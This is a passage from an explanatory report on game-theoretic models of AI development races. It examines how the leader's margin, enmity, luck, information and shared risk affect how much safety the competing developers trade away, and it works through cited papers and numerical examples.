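With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, a leader that chose a safety of 0.5 would be overtaken. The runner-up could win with a safety of just under 0.3, for a payoff of nearly 0.3, compared with 0.1 for staying behind. If the leader chooses 0.25, the runner-up would have to cut its safety to just under 0.05 to win, and it can get a payoff of 0.05 by staying behind. So the leader chooses 0.25, and the race ends in disaster three times in four. With the same enmity and a lead of 0.8, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

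| Lead | Leader's safety, enmity 1 | Enmity 0.8 | Enmity 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |

Two developers that are exactly level take no precautions, and disaster is certain. Both would prefer a race in which both took every precaution. At an enmity of 0.8, each would then have an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.6. But a developer that cut its safety to 0.99 would win for certain and raise its expected payoff to 0.99. Its rival would then do better to cut to 0.98, and each would keep cutting to just below the other's level until neither took any precautions.

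### An auction in which only the winner pays

Cutting safety in this race is like bidding in an auction. A developer that lowers its safety from 1 to 0.7 is in effect bidding 0.3 for first place, and if it wins, it faces a 30 per cent chance of disaster. A losing developer faces no risk from the precautions it skipped, because its system never does any damage. The race is therefore closer to an ordinary auction, where only the winner pays, than to an all-pay auction, where the losers pay too.

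The underdog therefore behaves differently than in an all-pay auction, where it often stays out because a losing bid is wasted money. A runner-up in the AI race wastes nothing by cutting its safety, so it has no reason to give up. At an enmity of 1, it gets nothing from a rival's success and would drop all its precautions, however far behind it was.

Even when only the winner's system is dangerous, the leader's safety rises with its lead. A runner-up with no precautions has none left to cut, so a leader that is 0.4 ahead can keep its safety at 0.4 and still finish first. The leader takes more precautions because the runner-up can't catch it as easily. This differs from the discouragement effect, since the runner-up can be as determined as ever.

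The argument therefore depends on the leader easing off, and favourites in the laboratory contests did not reliably do that. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, as in the model, a participant's risk-taking could hurt that participant only after a win or a tie. When both participants had just played safe, the one further ahead was less likely to choose unsafe development next. This is only weak evidence that leaders ease off, because the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance and the difference was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses.

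### Where enmity comes from

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, extend the model to two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, and give two reasons why enmity might be high. First, the states may already be hostile to each other. The US government overrode some of the safety concerns of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, because it feared Germany would get the atomic bomb first. It would presumably have been more careful if its rival had been Britain. Second, the technology may shift power so much that losing is dangerous no matter who wins. By contrast, even bitter enemies have little reason to cut corners on their next fighter jet, because being second to build it does them little harm.

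They also let the states differ in how much each minds a disaster. If autocracies mind it less than democracies do, an autocracy takes fewer precautions, and a democracy takes fewer when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

Developers can lower enmity by sharing the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends Armstrong and colleagues' model by having each firm promise to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose enmity is 0.8, the winner has pledged half its profits, and every firm values a donated dollar at 0.6 of a dollar of its own. A successful winner then gets 0.8 and a loser gets 0.4. The loser gets half as much as the winner instead of a fifth, which amounts to an enmity of 0.5. A lead of 0.2 now supports a safety of 0.4 instead of 0.25.

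In this design, the pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, and firms gain the most from signing when the race is most dangerous. The hard part may be enforcing the pledge against the winner, which might be rich and powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

A wide gap can have different effects in models of this kind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper on when states deploy a risky technology, a laggard that is only moderately hostile to the leader does not deploy it unless the laggard catches up.

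### When the better developer can lose

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the highest score always wins, so tiny differences matter enormously. Two developers with an enmity of only 0.01 take no precautions if they are level and every precaution if one is 0.01 ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace this rule with a contest success function:

chance of winning = exp(m × own score) ÷ [exp(m × own score) + exp(m × rival's score)]

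Here exp means 2.718 raised to the power in brackets, and m is decisiveness. A developer whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55 per cent of the time when m is 1, 73 per cent when m is 5 and 88 per cent when m is 10. The odds depend on the difference between the scores, whereas in a Tullock contest they depend on the ratio of the efforts.

As m grows without limit, the model turns into Armstrong and colleagues'. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the two sides' choices then approach

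leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

laggard's safety = (1 − enmity) × leader's safety

At an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.25 and the laggard's is 0.05. Their scores are then equal, so if the leader took any more precautions, it would lose the race to the laggard, whose system would almost certainly cause a disaster.

With some luck in the race, cutting safety is less tempting. Suppose two equal developers have the same safety and one cuts it by 0.01. The cut costs that developer 0.01 in the half of cases where it wins, or 0.005. It also raises its chance of winning by about 0.01 × m ÷ 4, and winning instead of losing is worth enmity × safety. The loss and the gain balance when

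safety = 2 ÷ (m × enmity)

with a maximum of 1 again. At an enmity of 0.8, equal developers choose a safety of 0.25 when m is 10 and 0.5 when m is 5. When m is 2.5 or less, they take every precaution, because a cut would change the odds too little to be worth the danger.

When the developers are unequal, the condition is simplest at an enmity of 1, where each developer's safety is 1 ÷ (m × its rival's chance of winning), up to the same maximum. The leader therefore becomes more careful as the laggard's chances shrink. The next table gives the risk of disaster at an enmity of 0.8 when both choose their best level of safety.

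| Lead | No luck | m = 10 | m = 5 | m = 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 70% | 47% | 4% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 56% | 39% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 18% | 12% | 6% |

When m is 5 or more, the closest race is the most dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues found the same in a simulation when both states knew each other's capability and enmity was close to 1. They fixed one state's capability at 0.5 and varied the other's, and the race was most dangerous when both were at 0.5.

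But luck makes the lead matter much less. Going from no lead to a lead of 0.2 lowers the risk by 25 percentage points when there is no luck, by about 5 points when m is 10 and by 3 points when m is 5. Luck also makes some lopsided races more dangerous, because the laggard, which takes fewer precautions than the leader, sometimes wins. At a lead of 0.8, the risk is zero without luck and 18 per cent when m is 10.

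The pattern reverses in the last column. Evenly matched developers take every precaution, and a gap adds a little danger because the laggard is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting corners. Even when only the winner's system is dangerous, then, a close rival reduces safety only if the race is decisive enough and the rivals dislike losing enough. At an enmity of 0.8, evenly matched developers cut safety only when m is above 2.5.

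Nobody can measure m directly, so racers act on what they believe about it. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the US government to forecast when it would have a bomb. It then spent heavily on speed, and went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller feared a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues had calculated that this was very unlikely.

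The example fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by 1942, so enmity had risen along with decisiveness, and either could explain why the Americans hurried. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn, based on their model, that hype about rapid and certain progress can make a race more dangerous than it needs to be.

### Splitting a fixed budget

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the same precautions set a developer back by the same amount whatever its size, but a developer with a fixed budget has to divide it between capability and safety. Suppose, as an illustration, that two developers have 100 units of computing power between them, and each divides its own units this way. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total capability effort, as in the lottery contest. If it wins, its chance of avoiding disaster is the share of its own budget that it put into safety. Losing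 is worth nothing, so enmity is 1.

If the developers have budgets B1 and B2 and put x1 and x2 into capability, developer 1's expected payoff is

x1 ÷ (x1 + x2) × (1 − x1 ÷ B1)

and its best response is

x1 = √(x2² + x2 × B1) − x2

Developer 2's formulas are the same with the labels swapped. With equal budgets of 50, both developers put a third of their computing power into capability, so the winner causes a disaster one time in three. The table shows how this changes as the budgets become less equal.

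| Budgets | Capability effort | Share of own budget | Larger developer wins | Risk of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 and 50 | 16.7 and 16.7 | 33% and 33% | 50% | 33% |
| 70 and 30 | 19.1 and 11.5 | 27% and 38% | 62% | 31% |
| 90 and 10 | 16.0 and 4.4 | 18% and 44% | 78% | 23% |

The closest race is again the most dangerous, but only slightly. When one developer has 70 units of resources and its rival has 30, the risk is about 2 points lower than between equals. As the gap widens, the larger developer becomes more careful, but the smaller one becomes less careful and still wins some races. At 90 against 10, the smaller developer wins about one race in five and causes two in five of the disasters.

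The smaller developer spends a larger share of its budget on capability because, as in the auction where only the winner pays, neglecting safety does it no harm if it loses. The bus companies could keep the money they did not spend on lobbying, but a developer in this race can use its remaining computing power only for safety, which helps only if it wins.

Enmity and the number of developers affect the risk more here than a moderate gap between rivals does. If losing to a safe rival is worth 0.5 instead of nothing, the risk with two equal developers drops from 33 to 20 per cent. If losing is worth nothing but five equal developers share the 100 units, the risk rises from 33 to 44 per cent.

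That agrees with what Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find when an industry splits into more firms. Doubling both budgets changes nothing in the illustration, because only their proportions matter, but in their model, everyone getting richer always speeds up AGI. Whether it also makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above a critical size. Above that size, firms race even though each expects to lose from achieving AGI.

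### Should rivals know how far apart they are?

A developer can use its lead to be careful only if it knows it is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. In one, no developer knows anyone's capability, including its own. In 2013 they thought AI research was close to this, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. In another, each developer knows only its own capability. In the third, every developer knows everyone's capability, as in the calculations so far.

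In the model, each developer's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to some maximum. When the maximum is high, skill and resources usually decide the race, and skipping precautions helps little. With two developers, one that knows neither capability chooses a safety level of the maximum ÷ (2 × enmity). One that knows only its own capability chooses that capability ÷ (1 + enmity). In both cases, safety is capped at 1. The table shows the risk of disaster averaged over all the capabilities the two developers might have.

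| Enmity | Highest possible capability | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

The race is always safest when developers know nobody's capability, including their own. Whether it is safer for them to know only their own capability or each other's as well depends on how much capability matters. A developer that knows only its own takes risks when it is weak, so the winner is dangerous only when both developers are weak. If each also knows the other's, even a strong leader takes risks whenever a strong rival is close behind. As the highest possible capability rises, the chance that both developers are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close,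 so secrecy becomes safer than openness. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning a harm that comes from people knowing something true. When enmity and the highest capability are both low, though, openness is safer.

When developers have full information, adding more of them makes the race more dangerous only because the leader is then more likely to have a close rival. For a given gap between the top two, a third developer doesn't affect the leader's safety.

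Luck strengthens the case for openness. Emery-Xu and colleagues set the enmity at 0.9 and the highest capability at 1.44, and find that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when m, which rises as luck matters less, is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer. Openness may reveal that the rivals are far apart, which gives them less reason to cut safety, or that they are close, which gives them more. As luck grows, close rivals become careful again much faster when they know each other's capability. With no luck, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas put the risk at about 49 per cent whether knowledge is public or private, so at these settings the extra danger from openness fades in the most decisive races.

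Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War history. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built more than 1,000 long-range missiles by 1965. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, while it had 40 itself. Accurate information might have prevented that race. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, showed the Americans that their rival was slightly ahead, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a satellite programme he had neglected. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret, and no rival raced to match it.

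These cases show that states' beliefs about their rivals affect how fast they build, but not that anyone took fewer precautions as a result, which is what the model is about. The paper uses the cases to explain its argument, not to test it.

Secrecy also looks worse if rivals can respond to each other over time. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, developers choose their safety level once, so none can reward a rival for holding back. Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy could undermine the trust that an agreement needs. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms exposed to the same disaster can each slow down for as long as the other does. The longer a firm can hide its newest capabilities, the larger the lead it can build before its rival reacts, which makes the truce more tempting to break and harder to keep.

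Telling rivals how capable a system is differs from telling them how to build it. In Gan's model, which assumes shared risk, companies that published every capability finding immediately would all work from the same frontier. They would be exactly level, which is the most dangerous position in Armstrong and colleagues' model, yet they would slow to the pace a common rule would set, because no company could gain a lead by racing. Gan points out that real releases fall short of this, since they come late, leave some research private and also reach foreign rivals.

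## Does closeness still matter when any developer's system can harm everyone?

Under shared risk, a careless developer can endanger everyone, including a rival that beats it. Every developer benefits from safety work, whoever does it, but only one wins the prize. Economists have studied much the same conflict of interest in models of war.

### Guns, butter and the paradox of power

The airport licence is worth $100,000 however much the bus companies spend on lobbying. In economic models of conflict, by contrast, each side divides a fixed stock of resources between producing goods and fighting over them, so the more they fight, the less there is to win. *Production Conflict Models* separates these models from Tullock's rent-seeking contests for this reason. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, apply similar reasoning to lawsuits and lobbying, where each party also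 spends resources to work against the other.

Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argued that the poorer side in these fights often gains ground on the richer side, because it has good reason to put a larger share of its resources into fighting.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas set out a simple version of the model, building on Hirshleifer's work and a 1992 paper by Skaperdas. Each unit of resources makes either one gun or one unit of butter. A side's chance of winning is its share of the guns, and the winner takes all the butter. Both sides make the same number of guns, even if one is almost three times as rich as the other, so each has an even chance of winning. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the paradox in the laboratory with 279 people and found support for it.

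To see what this means for AI, suppose, as an illustration, that guns are capability effort and butter is safety work. Two developers have 100 units of computing power between them. Each one's chance of winning is its share of total capability effort, and everyone survives with a probability equal to the share of all 100 units that goes into safety. Losing is worth nothing, and neither is a disaster. If the developers put x1 and x2 into capability and the prize is worth 100, developer 1's expected payoff is

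x1 ÷ (x1 + x2) × (100 − x1 − x2) ÷ 100 × 100

The last two factors cancel, and multiplying out the rest gives

100 × x1 ÷ (x1 + x2) − x1

This payoff is the same as a bus company's in the lottery contest for a licence worth 100, so the equilibrium is the same. Each developer puts 25 units into capability, which leaves 50 units for safety, and there is a 50% chance that everyone survives.

Neither developer's budget appears in the payoff, and a unit of safety work protects both developers equally, so a developer with 75 units faces the same choice as one with 25. Budgets matter only when the smaller developer has fewer than 25 units, too few to cover its share of the capability effort. If the budgets are 90 and 10, the smaller developer puts all 10 units into capability. The larger developer's best response is to put √(100 × 10) − 10, or 21.6, units into capability, and the chance of survival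 rises to 68 per cent.

| Budgets | Capability effort | Share of own budget | Larger developer wins | Everyone survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 and 50 | 25 and 25 | 50% and 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60 and 40 | 25 and 25 | 42% and 63% | 50% | 50% |
| 75 and 25 | 25 and 25 | 33% and 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 90 and 10 | 21.6 and 10 | 24% and 100% | 68% | 68% |

The smaller developer spends the larger share on capability because it has less to lose. Suppose the developers have 75 and 25 units of computing power and each puts a third into capability, which is 25 units for the leader and 8.3 for the laggard. The laggard would win one time in four, and everyone would survive two times in three. If the laggard moved one more unit from safety to capability, its chance of winning would rise by 2.25 points, which is worth about 1.5 points because winning only matters if everyone survives. The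 chance of survival would fall by one point, but the laggard would lose only 0.25 points from this because it wins only a quarter of the time. The leader would gain about 0.5 points from the same move and lose 0.75. So the laggard keeps moving units to capability until it matches the leader or runs out of computing power.

When the budgets are 75 and 25, the leader does all the safety work and wins no more often than the laggard. A laggard with a quarter of the total resources can therefore be as dangerous as an evenly matched rival.

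Two equal developers are also more likely to cause a disaster under shared risk than under winner-only risk, where the same budgets led to disaster one time in three. Under winner-only risk, a developer with 50 units that moved one unit out of safety lowered its own safety by two points. Under shared risk, the same move lowers everyone's safety by one point, so the developer bears less of the damage it does.

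### When the split matters again

A more decisive contest makes the race between equals more dangerous and makes the gap between developers matter again. Suppose each developer's capability effort is raised to the power m, as in the general Tullock contest. By Garfinkel and Skaperdas's formula, each developer puts m ÷ (m + 1) of the average budget into capability, provided its own budget is large enough, and the probability of survival is 1 ÷ (m + 1). The table gives the survival probability.

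| Budgets | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 and 50 | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 75 and 25 | 50% | 43% | 41% |
| 90 and 10 | 68% | 68% | 72% |

When m is 5, equal developers would each put almost 42 of their 50 units into capability. A developer with only 25 units cannot do that, and since a small advantage is enough to win, the leader can stay ahead with about 34 units and use the rest for safety. The chance of survival rises from 17 to 41 per cent. Hirshleifer noticed a related limit to his paradox, that the richer side gains on the poorer one when conflict is decisive enough.

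One developer may also be better at safety work than the other. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model, the side that is less productive at making butter makes more guns. If both developers have 50 units but one gets four times as much safety from each unit, it puts about 21 units into capability while its rival puts in about 42, so the developer that is better at safety wins only one time in three. Skaperdas and Vaidya emphasise the same result for ordinary economies, where people who produce more can end up with less if others can fight them for what they produce.

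Garfinkel and Skaperdas say the split of resources stops mattering only if the sides are indifferent to risk and their contributions can substitute for each other. For AI, substitution means the leader's safety work can make up for what the laggard skips. That could happen if the leader published its methods and the laggard used them, or if the leader's work helped the world defend against the laggard's system.

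Now suppose that each developer's system has to be safe on its own. The chance that a system is safe equals the share of its developer's budget spent on safety, and everyone survives only if both systems are safe. A rival's carelessness then reduces a developer's expected payoff by the same proportion whatever that developer does, so it doesn't affect the developer's best choice. The developers therefore make the same choices as in the fixed-budget race where only the winner's system was dangerous.

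| Budgets | Share of budget spent on capability | Disaster, only the winner's system is dangerous | Disaster, both systems are dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 and 50 | 33% and 33% | 33% | 56% |
| 70 and 30 | 27% and 38% | 31% | 55% |
| 90 and 10 | 18% and 44% | 23% | 54% |

When only the winner's system can cause harm, a wide gap between developers reduces the risk because the careless laggard usually loses. If a losing system can also cause harm, the laggard's neglect almost cancels out the leader's extra care, so the gap hardly affects the risk.

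### The most reckless developer decides

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, makes the risk depend only on the least careful developer. Each developer chooses how loosely to restrain its system. A looser system is stronger, but beyond some unknown threshold it causes a catastrophe that harms everyone. If there is no catastrophe, the developers compete in a Tullock contest in which looseness replaces effort and α denotes decisiveness.

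Polborn finds that every developer chooses the same restraint, even if some want to win much more than others. A developer that is stricter than its loosest rival can relax to that rival's level without adding danger, because the loosest rival determines the risk. Relaxing raises its chance of winning, so even a developer that barely cares about winning will do it.

Only a developer that puts no value on winning has no reason to take any risk of catastrophe. Polborn's example is Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, who wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. Even he later agreed to go ahead with the atomic bomb if the chance of destroying the earth was no more than about three in a million.

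Once all the developers are equally lax about safety, relaxing further adds danger for everyone, including the developer that does it. The developer that gains most from winning is the first to find the added danger worthwhile. If that developer doesn't want to relax further, neither do the others, and changing how much the others care about winning has no effect on the risk.

How much risk this developer will accept depends on decisiveness and on what Polborn calls the survival elasticity, the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when restraint loosens by 1 per cent. If that loosening cuts the chance of survival from 60 to 58.8 per cent, the elasticity is 2. Suppose two developers each value winning as much as they fear disaster, so that winning is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0 and disaster is worth −1. If one developer loosens restraint by 1 per cent, its chance of winning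 the contest rises and the chance of survival falls.

- Its chance of winning rises by α ÷ 4 percentage points, by the shortcut for two equal rivals.
- The chance of survival falls by a percentage equal to the elasticity. Each disaster costs the developer 1.5, which is the disaster itself plus the half a prize it would have expected otherwise.

Both effects are in proportion to the current chance of survival, so that chance cancels out. The developer stays put if

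1.5 × survival elasticity ≥ α ÷ 4

which means the elasticity must be at least α ÷ 6. With five developers, the gain is 0.16 × α and a disaster costs 1.2, so the elasticity must be at least 2α ÷ 15. In a more decisive contest, restraint therefore holds only where a little more looseness would be very dangerous. If α is high enough, nobody restrains anything, however little they value winning compared with avoiding disaster.

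In Polborn's example, the risk of catastrophe rises linearly with looseness. The table shows the lowest risk the developers can sustain, calculated with his formula.

| Decisiveness | Two developers, winning worth 1 | Five developers, winning worth 1 | Two developers, winning worth 0.1 | Five developers, winning worth 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14% | 12% | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 33% | 29% | 7% | 4% |
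| 30 | 83% | 80% | 42% | 32% |

A single developer would take no risk in this example, because it would win anyway. These figures are the best case. Every looser level of restraint is also an equilibrium, including none at all, since a developer gains nothing by being stricter than a rival that is already reckless. Polborn focuses on the best equilibrium because Hirshleifer argued in 1983 that people naturally settle on it in games of this kind. Polborn also notes that the worse equilibria disappear if the developers move one after another. Rivals that distrust each other and move at the same time might do worse.

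Adding developers slightly lowers the risk in this model, whereas in most other models a third or fifth developer makes the race riskier. With more rivals, a small increase in strength is less likely to decide who wins. Polborn writes that "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die," so the harm from a disaster does not shrink as developers are added.

Polborn's developers differ in what they stand to gain but not in initial strength, so his model does not directly show the effect of a lead. Suppose one developer's looseness counts for more, so that this developer wins three times in four when both are equally restrained. The laggard still copies the leader's restraint, since doing so has no downside. It now also decides the risk, because it expects less from surviving and so has less to lose. But an extra 1 per cent of looseness changes the odds less than it would between equals.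 When α is 1, the risk in the straight-line example falls only from 14 to 13 per cent. If the lead is large enough for the leader to win nine times in ten, the risk falls to about 8 per cent.

A close rival adds some danger even when any developer's system can harm everyone, but a clear lead removes little of that danger. This conclusion assumes that the same threshold applies to every system. If each system had its own hidden flaws, a careful developer would lower the overall risk by staying strict, and would have some reason not to copy a reckless one.

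The result also changes if strength costs money. Polborn says that developers with similar stakes would still choose the same level of strength, but those with much less to gain might stay well behind. The risk would then depend only on the most eager developers, and a laggard that could not afford to reach the frontier would not add to it.

### Taking speed out of the safety budget

In Polborn's model, developers can loosen restraint without giving anything up, whereas in his later paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, speed comes at the expense of safety. This helps explain why adding firms makes things worse in the later model and slightly better in the earlier one. The fixed-budget illustration has the same trade-off as the later model. If the same 100 units are divided equally among two, three or five developers, they put 50, 67 or 80 per cent into capability, and the risk of disaster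 is the same percentage.

Shared risk also gives a firm less reason to drop out. An underdog bus company that gives up loses only the licence, but an AI firm that stops racing is still exposed to whatever its rivals build, so it may as well try to win. According to the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda gives this as the reason firms in the model keep racing even when achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

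Suppose safe AGI is worth 2 to the firm that builds it, and a disaster costs every firm 3. One firm is already racing, with a 40 per cent risk of disaster. If a second firm joins, the risk rises to 50 per cent and each has an even chance of coming first. Even the winner then expects to gain 1 and lose 1.5. But the second firm still does better by joining, because it loses 1.0 on average if it joins and 1.2 if it stays out. If neither firm raced, neither would lose anything.

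The example assumes that each firm decides once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can keep adjusting their pace. According to Gan, the paper finds that they can race for ever if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high.

### How much of the hurry comes from the contest?

A company might go too fast because it wants to beat its rivals, or because it ignores most of the danger that its speed creates. Only the first reason depends on how close its rivals are. Gan tries to separate the two for three equal companies.

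He asks how much one more month of delay would have to improve safety before a company would accept it. He measures safety by cumulative hazard, a running total of the monthly risks during the takeoff period. Companies bound by a common rule would accept the delay if it cut cumulative hazard by 0.25 points, which makes up for getting their rewards a month later. A racing company would require a cut of about 8.3 points, which breaks down as follows.

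- It wants 0.25 points for the month's delay in its rewards, as before.
- It wants another 0.5 points because its own delay reduces only a third of the industry's hazard. Gan calls this part the hazard externality.
- It wants 7.5 points because a month's delay lowers its chance of winning the prize.

Gan then recalculates the risk of catastrophe without these motives, using two assumptions about how dangerous the race is at full speed because estimates differ widely. The middle two figures in the right-hand column follow from the shares he reports.

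| Situation | Catastrophe, if full speed carries a 75% risk | Catastrophe, if full speed carries a 25% risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three companies race | 75% | 25% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 12% | about 10% |
| Each company counts all the hazard it adds | 33% | about 8% |
| A common rule sets everyone's pace | 6% | 4% |

When the full-speed risk is 75 per cent, removing the contest closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule if it is done first, but only 39 per cent of that gap if the companies already count all the hazard they add. The average is 65 per cent. When the full-speed risk is 25 per cent, the average is 44 per cent, so the hazard externality accounts for more of the gap than the contest does.

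The two motives reinforce each other, so removing either one greatly reduces the risk. A company that counts only a third of the hazard it adds behaves as if all its reasons for speed, including its wish to win, were three times as strong.

Gan attributes a large share of the 8.3 points to the contest, but he acknowledges that his assumption about racing speed largely determines that share. He sets the contest's decisiveness so that companies race at the pace he assumes. If companies actually hurry because their investors demand it or because they overestimate their own safety work, his method would still attribute their speed to the contest. Halving the decisiveness lowers the risk from 75 to 49 per cent, and doubling it raises the risk to 81 per cent.

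Gan compares only companies that are exactly level, but his formulas also give a rough idea of how much pressure the contest would put on unequal ones. In his model, the chance of winning depends on differences in arrival dates, a form that Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed as an alternative to Tullock's ratio of efforts. A company one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins the prize 55 per cent of the time, so a year's lead helps a lot but doesn't guarantee a win.

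When three companies are level, the contest makes each month saved worth about 2.5 per cent of a company's expected payoff. If one company is a year ahead, a month saved is worth about 2.1 per cent to the leader and 2.3 per cent to each laggard. The pressure is greatest when all three are level, as the standard theory predicts, but a year's lead reduces it by only about a sixth for the leader and by less for the laggards. This calculation leaves out anything else a lead might change, such as how dangerous the leader's system already is.

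A gap can also open because one company chooses to slow down. In Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda's model, according to their university, a firm that convincingly commits to moving more cautiously should lead its competitors to slow down too, which could leave all of them better off. Gan's model of three companies gives a less encouraging result. If one company cuts its capability research to the level a common rule would set, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

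The rivals might not slow down. Gan finds that in a nearly level race, they slow down in response to a small cut only if the prize is more than three times what each company would be worth without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

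## Who cuts more corners: the leader, the equal or the laggard?

An AI developer that falls behind may ease off, as the underdog bus company did, or it may gamble. Cutting safety is partly a form of effort, because it frees resources for capability, and partly a gamble, because it may win the developer a race it would otherwise have lost or may cause a disaster. Underdogs tend to reduce their effort but to gamble more, so theory alone does not settle whether a laggard will cut safety.

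### Why a trailing contestant wants more luck

An ice hockey team that is a goal down with a minute left often replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker. This makes it more likely to score and much more likely to concede, but losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one. The leading team keeps its goalkeeper on the ice.

The two sales managers competing for a promotion face the same choice. Suppose one has a head start of 20 sales, they work equally hard, and the difference in their luck has a standard deviation of 20 sales. The underdog then wins 16 per cent of the time. If the underdog switches to a new product that sells equally well on average but far less predictably, raising the standard deviation to 40, their chance of winning rises to 31 per cent.

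| Favourite's head start | Standard deviation 20 | Standard deviation 40 | Standard deviation 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 sales | 16% | 31% | 40% |
| 40 sales | 2% | 16% | 31% |

Luck raises the underdog's chance of winning and lowers the favourite's by the same amount, so the favourite wants as little luck as possible. Equal rivals have even odds however much luck there is.

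Cutting safety also makes the outcome depend more on luck, and bad luck here means a disaster rather than a month of poor sales. With winner-only risk, though, a laggard faces that danger only if it wins.

### When the favourite gambles too

*Risk Taking in Asymmetric Tournaments* (Kräkel and Sliwka, 2004) shows that underdogs do not always gamble and favourites do not always play safe, because the amount of risk taken also affects how hard both sides work. The working-paper version (Kräkel and Sliwka, 2001) found that more risk lowers effort when the contestants' abilities are similar and raises it when they differ enough.

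Suppose each sales manager can sell either the usual range or the risky new product, and each sees the other's choice before deciding how hard to work. The standard deviation of the difference in luck is 20 sales if both sell the usual range, about 32 if one switches and 40 if both do. The table gives the expected payoffs, after the cost of effort, in thousands of dollars.

| Who sells the risky product | Head start of 5: favourite, underdog | Head start of 20: favourite, underdog |
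| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 41.2, 21.4 | 76.8, 8.5 |
| One of them | 48.5, 36.0 | 68.3, 21.0 |
| Both | 50.1, 40.1 | 65.3, 27.0 |

With a head start of 20 sales, more luck hurts the favourite, so it sells the usual range while the underdog sells the risky product. With a head start of 5, both sell the risky product. The favourite has little advantage to protect, and the extra luck cuts each manager's effort from about 19 sales to 10, which saves each of them nearly $14,000. In this example, the favourite switches to the risky product when its head start is less than about 10 sales.

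Kräkel and Sliwka also found that both sides may choose low risk. In a lopsided contest, more luck makes both sides work harder, so an underdog could choose low risk to avoid the extra work. In the sales example, the better odds that high risk gives the underdog always outweigh the extra work.

In *Optimal risk taking in an uneven tournament game with risk averse players*, Kräkel (2008) studied unequal rivals who work at different rates. He found conditions under which the favourite improves its chance of winning by taking more risk and the underdog by taking less. This happens because a change in risk also changes how much effort each side makes, and under those conditions the change in effort affects the odds more than the added or reduced luck does directly.

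A favourite can also protect its lead by copying the underdog's gamble. If the new product sells well or badly for both managers at once, the added luck cancels out when both sell it, and the favourite's chance of winning returns to 84 per cent. A leading AI developer might adopt a laggard's risky training method so that a breakthrough would not let the laggard overtake it. The leader would then also face any danger in that method.

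Experiments give some support to the idea that underdogs gamble. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) cite contest experiments, including one by Nieken and Sliwka (2010), and write that people often take greater risks when their chance of winning is low or the contest is closer to winner-take-all. Results also vary with the contest's rules, the participants' gender and whether they have won or lost before.

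### Why equals are tempted to cheat

Some shortcuts improve performance rather than make it less predictable, so they work more like extra effort than like a gamble. Doping, for example, makes an athlete faster, and economists including Berentsen (2002) and Kräkel (2007) have studied it with contest models.

Suppose a forbidden sales trick adds 10 sales, and the risk of being caught costs the manager who uses it $12,000 on average. For simplicity, both managers' efforts are fixed and the standard deviation of luck is 20 sales. The table shows how much the trick is worth to each manager if the other is honest.

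| Favourite's head start | Worth to the underdog | Worth to the favourite | Who cheats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $19,100 | $19,100 | Both |
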